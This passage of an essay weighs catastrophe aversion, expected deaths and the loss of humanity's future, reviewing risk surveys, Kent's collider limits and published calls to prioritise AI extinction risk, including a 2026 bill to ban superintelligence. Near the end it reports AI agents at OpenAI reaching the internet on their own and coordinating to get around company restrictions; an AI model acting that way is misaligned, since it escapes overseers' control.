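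Rheinberger and Treich take this to mean that 67% thought separate accidents were worse. But someone who thinks the two are equally bad would also disagree with the statement. Another question in the study let participants rate two safety schemes as equally good. Each scheme would prevent 25 to 30 deaths over 25 years, one in large accidents and the other in small ones. Of the participants, 23% preferred to prevent the large accidents, 46% preferred to prevent the small ones, and 31% thought the schemes equally good. Catastrophe acceptance was therefore the most common attitude, but fewer than half of the participants held it.

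The researchers also asked how strong these preferences were. By a simple average of the answers, preventing a death in a large accident was worth 0.98 times as much as preventing one in a small accident. Jones-Lee and Spackman now favour a different average, which gives 0.79 for the Underground study. If half of a group values A twice as much as B and the other half values B twice as much as A, the simple average is 1.25 in favour of A or 1.25 in favour of B, depending on which way the ratios are taken. Their method gives 1.

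Even so, the 0.79 figure may overstate how much less people cared about deaths in large accidents. Some participants doubted that money could prevent such accidents, because each has a unique and unpredictable cause. They may have preferred to spend money where it was more likely to work, even if they thought large accidents were terrible.

Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, report that people wanted to pay substantially more for safety on the Underground than on the roads. They attribute this entirely to control, voluntariness and responsibility, not to the possibility of large accidents. In 1994, British Rail valued preventing a death at £2 million, 2.8 times its ordinary figure, when a risk affected many people who had little or no control over it, or when the existing level of risk was high. It based the higher value on expert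 judgement, and the experts did consider catastrophic potential, among other factors. Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010), in *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety*, surveyed the public twice and found that people did not place a significantly higher value on preventing a death when the accident had several victims.

*Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion* (Rheinberger, 2010) looked for the same premium in road safety. In one experiment, people chose between policies that differed in how often accidents happened and how many people died. Their choices implied an aversion exponent of 0.84, which means an accident that kills six people counts as about 4.5 accidents that kill one. The experiment involved between one and six deaths a year, so we should not extend the exponent to billions. If we did, and scored total deaths, the extinction outcome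 in the four-outcome example would be a third as bad as the scattered deaths.

### Results that went the other way

Hammerton and his colleagues reported one of the three catastrophe-averse results in the technical note *Equity and Public Risk*. They asked people to imagine a group of 100 and choose between the two options described earlier: one certain death or an equal independent risk for everyone. The independent risks carry a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that two or more people do. Of 118 people, 100 chose the certain death. But when Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people chose the independent risks.

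Hubert and colleagues found strong catastrophe aversion among 22 senior French administrators. They asked how likely an accident with 100 or 1,000 deaths would have to be to seem as bad as a 1 in 10 chance of an accident with ten deaths. A catastrophe-neutral person would answer 1 in 100 for 100 deaths, and a catastrophe-averse person would give a lower probability. Rheinberger and Treich advise caution about this result because the administrators were responsible for local safety and may have considered other constraints on their decisions. For example, an official who expects to lose her job after a large accident has a reason to fear it that the public doesn't share.

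Itaoka and colleagues asked people what they would pay to reduce the risks of fossil fuels and nuclear power. Participants considering a nuclear accident that could kill between 4,000 and 20,000 people paid attention to the number of deaths and not to the probability. This is the best survey evidence for catastrophe aversion in the review, and it involves far more deaths than most of the other studies. However, people dread nuclear accidents and have little control over them, so we can't tell whether participants reacted to the number of deaths or to the technology. The same problem would arise in a survey about AI disasters.

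### Framing, numbing and fairness

The wording of a question can reverse which option most people choose. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. Under one programme, 400 people die for certain. Under the other, there is a one in three chance that nobody dies and a two in three chance that all 600 do. When the researchers described the programmes by the number of deaths, 78% of participants chose the gamble. When they described them by the number of people saved, 72% chose the certain option. Druckman later described both the deaths and the survivors, and 43% chose the certain option.

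Framing matters for the count of 13 to 3 because researchers have often asked about deaths rather than lives saved. Fischhoff considered it natural to ask about deaths, and at least 70% of his participants chose the gamble in every version. If more researchers had asked about lives saved, catastrophe aversion would probably look more common. Framing explains less of the Underground result because neither scheme was a gamble to avoid a certain loss.

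A different explanation is that people cannot feel the difference between large numbers of deaths. Fetherstonehaugh and colleagues found that when very many lives were at risk, people's judgements of aid hardly depended on how many it would save. They call this psychophysical numbing and compare it to our senses, which notice a small change in a weak stimulus more easily than the same change in a strong one. If each further death adds less to the feeling, an accident with 1,000 victims will seem less than ten times as bad as one with 100, which corresponds to an exponent below 1.

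Fairness explains some of the other results. In another question from Keller and Sarin, 100 islanders could catch a fatal disease, and a health officer has too little serum to protect them fully. She can give everyone the same dose, which leaves each person with a 10% risk of death. Or she can give a double dose to the 50 people in the north and none to the 50 in the south, which leaves each northerner with a 5% risk and each southerner with a 15% risk. Ten people die on average in either case, and 52 of 53 participants chose equal doses.

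Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance, because the death toll varies more when everyone gets the same dose. But it varies only slightly more, with a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths for equal doses and 2.96 for unequal ones. The participants were almost certainly responding to the unfairness of leaving half the island without serum. Keller and Sarin also asked which option was fairer, and people nearly always named the one they had chosen. A preference for fairness is no reason to be less concerned about AI extinction, which would threaten northerners and southerners alike.

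People also consider who is to blame. Rheinberger's participants said that a planner should be held responsible for many small accidents, but regarded rare large ones as chance events. Olivola and Sagara changed people's choices in the disease problem by first showing them different patterns of death tolls from other events. This suggests that we judge a disaster partly by comparing it with others we have heard of, and no past event could serve as a comparison for human extinction.

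People usually give small probabilities too much weight when they gamble with money. This bias should also make them more averse to catastrophes, because a remote chance of a huge accident would worry them more than its expected deaths warrant. Most of the results point the other way, so Rheinberger and Treich think other psychological factors outweigh the bias.

### Newer experiments and larger numbers

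A few of the questions in the review involve more than 1,000 deaths. Fischhoff's went up to 100,000, Fetherstonehaugh's up to 20,000, and a ranking question of Sunstein's up to 200 million, the only one on the scale of a mass-casualty AI disaster. All of these count as evidence for catastrophe acceptance. If numbing explains the answers, larger death tolls would make the numbing worse.

More recent work points towards neutrality. Dalafave and Viscusi (2024), in *Errata*, give corrected figures for a survey in which Americans chose between preventing deaths from mass shootings and preventing deaths from other gun homicides. When each option would prevent 20 deaths, 53% considered them equally good, 23% preferred to prevent the mass shooting deaths and 24% the other homicides. When one option would prevent 30 deaths and the other 20, between 55% and 60% chose to prevent the larger number, whichever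 kind of killing it was. Some people's choices did not depend on the numbers. About a quarter chose to prevent 20 deaths from mass shootings rather than 50 from other homicides, and when the numbers were reversed, 30% chose to prevent the 20 deaths from other homicides.

People may react strongly to a large disaster after it happens without having tried harder to avoid it. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) combined seven experiments in which 841 students played a computer game about choosing a house. In one village, a disaster struck in one round out of 100 and hit about 90% of the houses. In another, a disaster struck in one round out of ten and hit about 9% of them, so the risk to any single house was the same. Players were more likely to move away after a large disaster than after a small one, but over the whole game they chose the two villages about equally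 often. Players lost game points, not lives, but the result supports the earlier warning against inferring an aversion exponent from public alarm at past accidents.

People often seem to mind financial losses less when others suffer them too. Rheinberger and Treich cite an experiment by Friedl and colleagues in which people paid more to insure against a loss that struck them independently than against one that struck everyone together. *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect* (Manghi and Di Cagno, 2025) cites studies of earthquake insurance in which people were less willing to buy cover when they heard that a quake would affect their whole community. Part of the reason may be that governments often help after a large disaster, which no one could do after extinction.

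### How the public compares extinction with near-extinction

The survey mentioned earlier, in which fewer than a quarter of participants agreed with Parfit, comes from *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), a study of about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. In a preliminary survey of 183 Americans, 78% said that human extinction would be bad, and most felt strongly that it should be prevented. When the researchers asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral, so the moral premise of the lost-future argument had only weak support.

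The main experiments adapted Parfit's comparison. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100%. Those who put no catastrophe first and 100% last then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% killed or between 80% and 100% killed. The researchers chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make it more plausible that humanity could recover.

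Other groups saw altered versions. In one, the catastrophes killed zebras, and in another they killed nobody but left people unable to have children. A third version added a reminder to consider long-term consequences, including the possibility of recovery. In the last, humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or depression if it survived. The table gives the percentage who thought the step from 80% to 100% was greater, among those who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

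| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The original version cannot show whether a person picks the last step because it ends the future or because they give very large death tolls far more weight. If we score each outcome as the share of people killed raised to an aversion exponent γ, the second reason makes the last step larger only when 0.8 to the power γ is less than one half, which requires γ to be above about 3.1. When γ is 1.2, the first step accounts for 77% of the total. Mildly catastrophe-averse people would also have sided with the majority, so the majority's answer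 does not show that people are catastrophe neutral or accepting.

In the sterilization version, there are no mass deaths, but humanity still loses its future. If people thought extinction uniquely bad because everyone dies together, fewer of them should have chosen the last step here. Instead, the share doubled in Britain and rose in the United States, though the US increase narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). This is the study's best evidence that concern about the lost future doesn't depend on clustered deaths.

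Even so, most people chose the first step, and sterilization would still harm living people. If 80% of people became sterile, more than six billion would lose the chance to have children, and many would be heartbroken. Someone who considered only this harm would see the first step as four times as large as the second.

When the victims are zebras instead of humans, the proportion killed and the loss of the species stay the same, but people presumably feel less for the individual victims. Schubert and colleagues conclude that sympathy for human victims draws attention away from the loss of the species. The answers also suggest that some people care about the survival of a species for its own sake, since few of them can have been thinking about what future zebras would achieve. Their concern is closer to the view, described earlier, that we should conserve humanity as we would other valuable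 things.

Neither the reminder nor the promise of utopia changes the number of human deaths, so extra weight for clustered deaths can't explain why the share rose. The reminder shows that some people had not considered the long term or had doubted that humanity would recover, though others may have taken it as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. The promise of utopia raised the share much further, so the quality of the future also matters to people. In the preliminary survey, participants expected the future to be only slightly better than the present, which may be one reason why so few agreed with Parfit without prompting.

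### Beliefs about extinction in the United States and China

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys and two experiments from 2022 to 2024. One survey covered 143 people in China, and the other participants were American. About 70% of the Chinese participants said that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, compared with 69% and 66% in the two American surveys. Between 21% and 27% thought it neither good nor bad, and fewer than 10% thought it good.

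The Americans also rated reasons why extinction would be bad, giving the highest ratings to the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations and the pain of the people dying. Most participants imagined a catastrophe in which everyone died with great suffering. They thought painful extinction was worse than painless extinction, but on average considered both bad. The researchers did not ask about near-extinction, so we can't infer from these answers whether people see extinction as uniquely bad.

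How much priority people gave to extinction depended heavily on the question. In one American survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. In another, participants ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes. The first survey's question listed no alternatives, which made it easier to call extinction the highest priority.

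Participants' median estimate of the chance of extinction within about a century was 5% in both American surveys and 15% in China, although the difference between the countries was not statistically significant. The researchers also asked how likely extinction would have to be to deserve the highest priority. The median answers were 30% in the United States and 40% in China. Most participants, 71% of the Americans and 64% of the Chinese, set this threshold above their own estimate of the risk.

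These thresholds are hard to reconcile with counting expected deaths. A 30% chance of extinction means 2.4 billion expected deaths, and a 5% chance means 400 million, more than the population of the United States. Some participants may have doubted that more spending would help. Although 92% agreed that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, the researchers did not ask how much a given effort would achieve.

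Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment, 1,000 Americans said how likely human extinction would have to be to deserve the highest priority. Half first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. Someone who goes by expected deaths would set the threshold about 8,000 times lower for extinction than for the city. Considering the city first reduced the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it made no significant difference to how participants divided resources between extinction and five current issues, such as healthcare and education.

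In the other experiment, with 568 people, half took a 10-to-15-minute lesson on multiplying the probability of an outcome by its size. Most applied this correctly in practice questions. The lesson group's threshold and priorities were about the same as the other group's, but its median estimate of the risk was lower, at 5% instead of 12%. The researchers suggest that priorities may be fairly fixed, or that people already reason in roughly this way. Alternatively, participants may have learned the method without accepting that it should decide what governments do.

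Priorities differed between the two experiments. On a scale from −3 (strongly prioritize the current issue) to +3 (strongly prioritize extinction), people given no special instruction averaged 0.54 in the experiment with the city and −0.68 in the one with the lesson, so it would be unwise to tell a government that the public leans either way.

### Public opinion and what is right

Most people's disagreement with Parfit is weak evidence that he was wrong, because agreement was about twice as common in the groups reminded of the long term. In a blog post on the study, also called *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert writes that people's views on extinction may be relatively unstable, partly because the questions are hard and most people have not thought about them much.

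Survey answers that change between versions of a question aren't always mistaken. In the disease problem, saving 200 people out of 600 is the same as letting 400 die, so nobody should prefer the certain option in one description and the gamble in the other. A promise of utopia, by contrast, changes what extinction would destroy, so people who care about the future should respond to it. But we learn from their response only what they would think if the future were going to be wonderful, which is no reason to expect that it will be.

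The cause of a judgement also affects how seriously we should take it. If people accept clustered deaths because they can't imagine large numbers, their choices are poor evidence that large disasters deserve less weight. If they do so to share a risk fairly, they have a moral reason, but it applies only where the alternative is less fair. Similarly, if catastrophe aversion comes from a dread of nuclear power, it would not justify giving extra weight to every large accident.

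Among people devoted to reducing existential risk, 86% agreed with Parfit without any prompting. Members of the public who did better on a test of reflective thinking also agreed more often than others. But people who already believe that extinction is uniquely bad are the most likely to devote themselves to preventing it, so the first group's agreement may explain their choice of cause instead of resulting from what they learned. This weakens the case for giving more weight to people who have thought hard about extinction.

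Surveys are much better evidence about what the public wants. Rheinberger notes that many government agencies give extra weight to large accidents to reflect society's aversion to them. The surveys mostly fail to find this aversion, so an agency that wants to keep the extra weight needs a different justification, such as the damage a large accident does to institutions.

Public wishes also matter directly to Shulman and Thornley, who would count what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of the future. The median American in one of Coleman and colleagues' surveys said that 11% of global income should go to reducing extinction risk, and guessed that 2% already does. An average American who contributed 11% of their income would pay thousands of dollars a year, compared with the $5 that Shulman and Thornley suppose. The 11% figure is hard to believe because participants did not have to give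 up anything to choose it. A government would need to ask what people would actually pay before using their answers to set a budget.

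## Which reason published calls for AI priority depend on

People who call for priority do not always say whether they are counting present deaths or future lives. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent asked how unlikely the destruction of the Earth would have to be before a laboratory could reasonably run an experiment that might cause it. He treated the two separately, working out one limit on the risk that counts only people then alive and a much stricter one that also counts people who would come later.

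### Two limits for a particle collider

The experiment was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people feared that it could create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would fuse with ordinary matter in a runaway reaction that eventually consumed the planet. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also argued from observation that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature, and the Moon and stars have survived them. Dar and colleagues calculated that the chance of a disaster that quickly destroyed the Earth was below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten years, which they regarded as safe.

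Kent multiplied 2 in 100 million by the world population, which was then 6 billion, and got 120 expected deaths. He thought it clear that no government would have authorized a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, so this limit alone should not reassure anyone. The other group's most cautious limit, 1 in 100,000, allows 60,000 expected deaths. The group had first described an even weaker limit, 1 in 10,000, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but dropped the remark after Kent criticized it. These figures are all upper limits, and Kent stresses that the true risk may be zero.

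The head of a safety panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But Kent's calculation assumes only that a large number of deaths is at least as bad as the sum of the same number of single deaths. A catastrophe-neutral person accepts this assumption, but a catastrophe-accepting person may not. The road safety experiment by Rheinberger doesn't justify applying its exponent of 0.84 to 6 billion deaths, but if we did so, the risk would be only as bad as about four certain deaths.

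Kent then compared the collider with British policy on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators to keep reducing risks until they fell below one in a million per year, even for accidents that would kill only about five people. A one in a million chance of five deaths is 5 × 10^−6 expected deaths. For a disaster that kills 6 billion people to be no worse than this, its yearly probability p must satisfy

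p × 6 × 10^9 ≤ 5 × 10^−6,

so p can be at most about 8 × 10^−16. Kent rounds this to 10^−15 and argues that an acceptable risk must be well below it.

To include future lives, he supposes that 10 billion people are alive at any time, that each lives for 100 years and that humanity lasts another billion years. Extinction would then prevent 10^10 × 10^9 ÷ 10^2 = 10^17 lives. That is about 10 million times the present population, so the limit tightens by the same factor, to 10^−22 per year. Giving extra weight to clustered deaths has a much smaller effect. An aversion exponent of 1.2 applied to total deaths would tighten the first limit by a factor of about 65, to roughly 10^−17.

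One step in Kent's case for the stricter limit is weak. He notes that the Board's guidelines protect people at any future time at least as much as people today, and he takes this as some support for counting future lives. But a rule against poisoning people in the year 3000 protects people who will exist, and it does not imply that it would be a loss if nobody existed then. Kent concedes that it is hard to say who bears the loss when future people never live.

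He also asks readers whether it would be far worse if everyone died than if almost everyone did. He expects people who answer no to reject his argument about future lives, but they can still accept the limit of 10^−15. He thought policy should follow the majority's view and that nobody yet knew what it was. The survey by Schubert and colleagues suggests that many people would answer no, although its question was slightly different. Someone can think extinction is far worse than near-extinction and still think the difference between peace and near-extinction is greater.

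Neither limit accounts for the experiment's possible benefits. Kent accepts that these could justify a higher risk, but the experiment's supporters would then have to argue that the risk was worth taking rather than negligible. The same applies to AI. If AI progress is slow, the median expert in the survey described earlier saw a 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. That is over 100 billion times what a yearly limit of 10^−15 would allow. Anyone who defends building advanced AI at that level of risk has to appeal to its benefits, whether or not future lives count.

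Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a more lenient standard, the "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk of extinction if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 10^−9 per year. This allows six expected deaths a year. Kent finds the reasoning hard to accept, because the fact that far more people die of natural causes could not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year.

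Kent's stricter limit adds more lives to the loss, while Posner's valuation of extinction, described earlier, includes a premium for horror that raises the value of each life to 3.5 times the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure. With 12 billion deaths, an aversion exponent of only 1.05 would have the same effect as Posner's premium, whereas counting future lives multiplied Kent's estimate of the loss by 10 million. Posner's premium is also ambiguous, because people might feel horror at so many deaths or at the end of the species. If 1% of people survive, the premium should still apply if the horror is at the deaths, but not if it is at the end of the species.

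### Four changes to the disaster

We can tell which reason an argument depends on by changing one feature of the disaster at a time and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

1. **Future lives count for nothing.** Humanity still ends, but we give no weight to the people who would have been born later.
2. **The same deaths come gradually.** The expected number of early deaths stays the same, but people die in separate incidents, in a steady and predictable toll. The chance that humanity ends also stays the same, because births might stop.
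3. **1% survive and recover.** The disaster kills 99% of people, and the remaining 80 million rebuild completely.
4. **Machines carry on.** Everyone dies, but machines replace us, in similar numbers and with lives worth as much as ours.

Rheinberger and Treich ignore dates when they define a catastrophic risk, so deaths have to be predictable as well as gradual to avoid the clustering that catastrophe-averse people dislike. If an AI system might kill everyone over fifty years instead of in a day, the total would still be either zero or 8 billion, and someone who is catastrophe-averse in their sense would mind it just as much. A predictable toll removes the clustering. For instance, 800,000 certain early deaths a year for a century have the same expected total as a 1% chance of 8 billion deaths.

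The table gives the results for someone who puts extinction first for a single reason.

| Reason | Future lives count for nothing | Deaths come gradually | 1% survive and recover | Machines carry on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | survives | survives | survives | survives |
| Catastrophe aversion | survives | weakens | survives | survives |
| Loss of future lives | fails | survives | fails | fails |
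| Loss of humanity itself | survives | survives | fails | survives |

The last row covers people who want humanity to continue for its own sake, or who feel a debt to earlier generations. Ignoring future lives does not affect their case, so on the first test alone they would look as if they cared only about deaths, but the third test shows that they don't. Someone who counts expected deaths would still prioritize extinction risk after all four changes, provided extinction was likely enough to deserve priority in the first place.

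The tests show what a conclusion depends on, which may differ from what its author cares about. For example, an author may care deeply about future generations and still make an argument that doesn't depend on their interests.

### Machines that carry on

The fourth test matters more for AI than for an asteroid or a pandemic, because an AI system that caused human extinction might also replace humanity. Greaves thinks that a definition based on extinction should refer to the premature end of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life" rather than to the human species, because equally valuable beings might replace us. She adds that even machines that feel nothing could prevent the loss if they created many other beings with good lives.

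A successor of this kind can prevent the loss of the future even though all 8 billion people now alive still die. If they die together, a catastrophe-averse person has as much reason to object as if there were no successor.

Nobody can be sure in advance that a machine's life would be worth anything. Suppose the successors fully make up for the lost future with probability q and otherwise don't make up for any of it. If the future would have contained 10^17 lives, the expected loss is (1 − q) × 10^17 lives, which is less than the 8 billion present deaths only if q is above 99.99999%. If it would have contained 50 billion lives, as in Thorstad's model with a 20% risk per century, q only has to be above 84%. Someone who expects an enormous future therefore has to be practically certain that machine successors would make up for its loss before the prospect of them weakens the lost-future argument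 much.

By the same arithmetic, the lost-future argument alone would support replacing humanity with machines if their lives would be better than ours. On the total view, 10^17 machine lives that were each 1% better than the human lives they replaced would add as much value as 10^15 human lives, which is more than 100,000 times the number of people who would die to make room for them. Anyone who thinks this replacement would be wrong needs another reason, such as the wrong done to the people killed or a wish for humanity itself to continue.

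### What particular calls need

Bostrom's 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, clearly depends on the lost-future argument. He valued reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point at 100 million lives or more. If future lives count for nothing, that reduction saves only 80 lives in expectation (8 billion × 10^−8). This is worth a fair amount of money, but it would rank below a vaccine that saved a thousand people.

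His conclusion also fails if 1% survive and recover. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) points out that he called less ambitious charity "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", and that his approach gives little moral weight to disasters that don't affect humanity's long-term potential. The machine test gives the same result, because he defines existential risk by the fate of intelligent life that originated on Earth, not of humans specifically. Under his definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable human life is an existential catastrophe if technology stops advancing well short of its limits. Nobody has to die early in that case, so concern about deaths cannot explain why he includes it.

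Ord's *The Precipice* is harder to classify because he gives several reasons. He is concerned with humanity's long-term potential and considers AI the largest threat to it over the next century. Much of his case would disappear if future lives did not count, but his appeals to past generations and to the virtues of a civilization would remain. If 1% of people survived and humanity recovered fully, most of his reasons for giving the disaster special priority would no longer apply. Cremer and Kemp note that he would still spend something on large disasters because they can make an existential catastrophe more likely, but a full recovery rules that out. The result of the machine test depends on whether machines could fulfil what he means by humanity's potential.

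*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes the AI researcher Richard Ngo's worry, from his widely read introduction to the technical problem, that humanity might "lose the ability to create a valuable and worthwhile future". Ngo is worried about losing control, and the passage does not mention deaths, so his concern does not depend on whether people die suddenly or gradually. If survivors regained control and recovered, the future he describes would be safe. But the phrase could refer to the future of people now alive or to that of later generations, and it leaves open whether a worthwhile future created by machines would be good enough.

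The best-known call for priority gives no reason for it. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places this risk "alongside" others such as pandemics and nuclear war. The *AI Safety Briefing*, a document that urges Congress to act, reprints the statement. The comparison may suggest that the organizers had deaths in mind, since pandemics and nuclear war would probably leave survivors, though people who care mainly about the future also worry about these disasters. The word "alongside" also lets a person sign without agreeing that AI extinction should come before everything else.

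Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize the deaths in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If extinction is almost certain once anyone builds superintelligence, building it means nearly 8 billion expected deaths, which is reason enough to stop even without counting future lives. The conclusion would also hold if 1% of people survived, since 7.92 billion would still die. A 99% risk even exceeds the 97% threshold in the simplest version of Bostrom's 2026 model.

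Catastrophe aversion adds almost nothing to the case for stopping, because a nearly certain death toll hardly varies. The risk estimate matters far more. A 1% risk means 80 million expected deaths, which a person who hoped that superintelligence would greatly extend life might accept.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of other advanced systems until a new federal department had set safety rules. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that either matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks or can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the US government. Cappelletti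 (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports a definition that also mentions humanity's destruction. The summary sets out prohibitions and penalties but does not cite deaths or future lives as reasons for them.

The sponsors give their reasons in a separate announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders argues that AI companies are losing control of their technology, and that the people of the world, not a handful of executives, should decide humanity's future. Casar mentions the security, freedom and lives of Americans. The announcement also warns that AI could help create biological weapons that might kill tens of millions of people.

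Sanders has since given other examples. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), he worries about a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and about harm to democratic institutions and the financial system. The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, such as the ability to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In a December Senate speech covered in Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), he said experts warn that AI "could potentially wipe out all of humanity". *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that he also raised jobs, privacy and children's emotional wellbeing.

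Most of these reasons don't depend on clustering or future lives, so the case for the bill passes all four tests. A biological weapon that killed 50 million people would leave more than 99% of humanity alive, and the sponsors consider that prospect bad enough to justify action. Sanders and Casar would want to prevent machines from replacing us, however good the machines' lives were. Their concern about who decides humanity's future would apply even if nobody died. That concern is separate from the three views compared here, and is probably the reason the bill depends on most.

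Sanders also said that he would "rather be safe than sorry". He was replying to people who think experts' fears are misplaced, so his point is about how to act when nobody knows the probability. This differs from catastrophe aversion, which is about how deaths cluster.

The evidence in the announcement supports the argument about control better than it supports a prediction of extinction. The announcement describes an incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The incident is good evidence that a leading company had failed to control its systems, but it provides little evidence about how likely such a failure is to kill everyone.

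The next table compares the calls. "Survives" means that the case for priority, or for a ban, still works after the change.

| Call | Future lives count for nothing | Deaths come gradually | 1% survive and recover | Machines carry on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2013 | fails | survives | fails | fails |
| Ord, *The Precipice* | survives in part | survives | mostly fails | depends on what counts as humanity |
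| Ngo, 2020 | unclear | survives | fails | unclear |
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | gives no reason | gives no reason | gives no reason | gives no reason |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | survives | survives | survives | survives |
| Sanders and Casar, summary of the bill | gives no reason | gives no reason | gives no reason | gives no reason |
| Sanders and Casar, reasons given elsewhere | survives | survives | survives | survives |

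None of these calls depends on catastrophe aversion, partly because of the probabilities involved. If extinction is likely, the expected deaths are reason enough to act. If we can change its probability only by a minute amount, catastrophe aversion with an exponent of around 1.2 is too weak to make doing so an overwhelming priority, and only the loss of a huge future would. Catastrophe aversion would matter most for risks in between, where the expected deaths from extinction are close to those from AI's other harms.

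None of these calls confuses the reasons either, for example by arguing that AI extinction is worst because 8 billion people would die at once, and then defending this by citing trillions of people who would never be born. Someone can hold both views, but evidence for one does not support the other. Readers are more likely to confuse extinction with catastrophe more broadly. Cremer and Kemp complain that the media repeatedly describe Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction. The *AI Safety Briefing* could lead to a similar mistake because it quotes the statement on extinction shortly after an estimate, from Anthropic's chief executive, of a 10–25% chance of "civilizational catastrophe". Multiplying that estimate by 8 billion would not give the expected number of deaths, because a civilization could collapse and leave many people alive.

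### Whether supporters need to agree on the reason

Cremer and Kemp think researchers have tied the study of catastrophes too closely to one moral outlook, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". They say it combines total utilitarianism, a strong priority for the far future, and transhumanism, the view that exploring enhanced forms of human life is valuable. They argue that few people hold all three views. In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

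Cremer and Kemp propose separating research into the causes of catastrophes and extinction from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. A researcher could then estimate the chance that AI will kill everyone without first deciding what the future is worth. That is much harder when estimating the chance that AI will destroy humanity's potential, because people disagree about what that potential is. Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and then reflect on its potential. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't identify the threats to our potential until we know what it is.

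The separation would make estimates of risk clearer, but it wouldn't settle which risks to prioritize. To choose between an AI risk and a climate risk, someone has to decide whether 8 billion deaths are ten times as bad as 800 million or much worse. Even a researcher who only counts deaths has made a moral choice about what to measure. Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis will always depend partly on values, and want a wider public to help decide which risks are worth taking.

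A supporter of the 2023 statement could reply that leaving out the reason is an advantage, because people who disagree about ethics may still agree that extinction would be terrible, and so can all sign. Cremer and Kemp come close to this defence, since they think most people would want to avoid extinction but see far less agreement about which futures are worth protecting. They mention the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent later people from being born. She and Bostrom could both support a call to prevent extinction.

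The public may be in a similar position. Giella reports a Politico poll in which about two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. A politician can seek their support for a safety law without first settling population ethics.

Leaving out the reason causes more trouble when supporters compare extinction with AI's other harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that people often define AI safety by catastrophic risks from future systems, which pushes research on bias, privacy and misinformation to the margins. They want people to judge each attempt to reduce harm from AI on its merits, without arbitrary distinctions. Someone who accepts the lost-future argument has a reason to treat extinction separately, because it causes a loss that a harm with survivors normally doesn't. But if the aim is to minimise expected deaths, a diffuse harm should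 come first when it will kill more people on average and costs no more to prevent. An organisation that works only on extinction therefore has to give its reason to persuade people who worry about both kinds of harm.

Supporters may also disagree about how to spend a budget once they have it. Suppose a government can either halve the risk of an AI disaster that would kill everyone or build a refuge where 10,000 people would certainly survive it and rebuild. If the future holds 10^17 lives, the refuge is almost twice as good, because it saves nearly all of them, while halving the risk saves half in expectation. If only the deaths of people alive today count, halving the risk is 400,000 times as good as the refuge.

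## What follows for AI disasters that kill many people but not everyone

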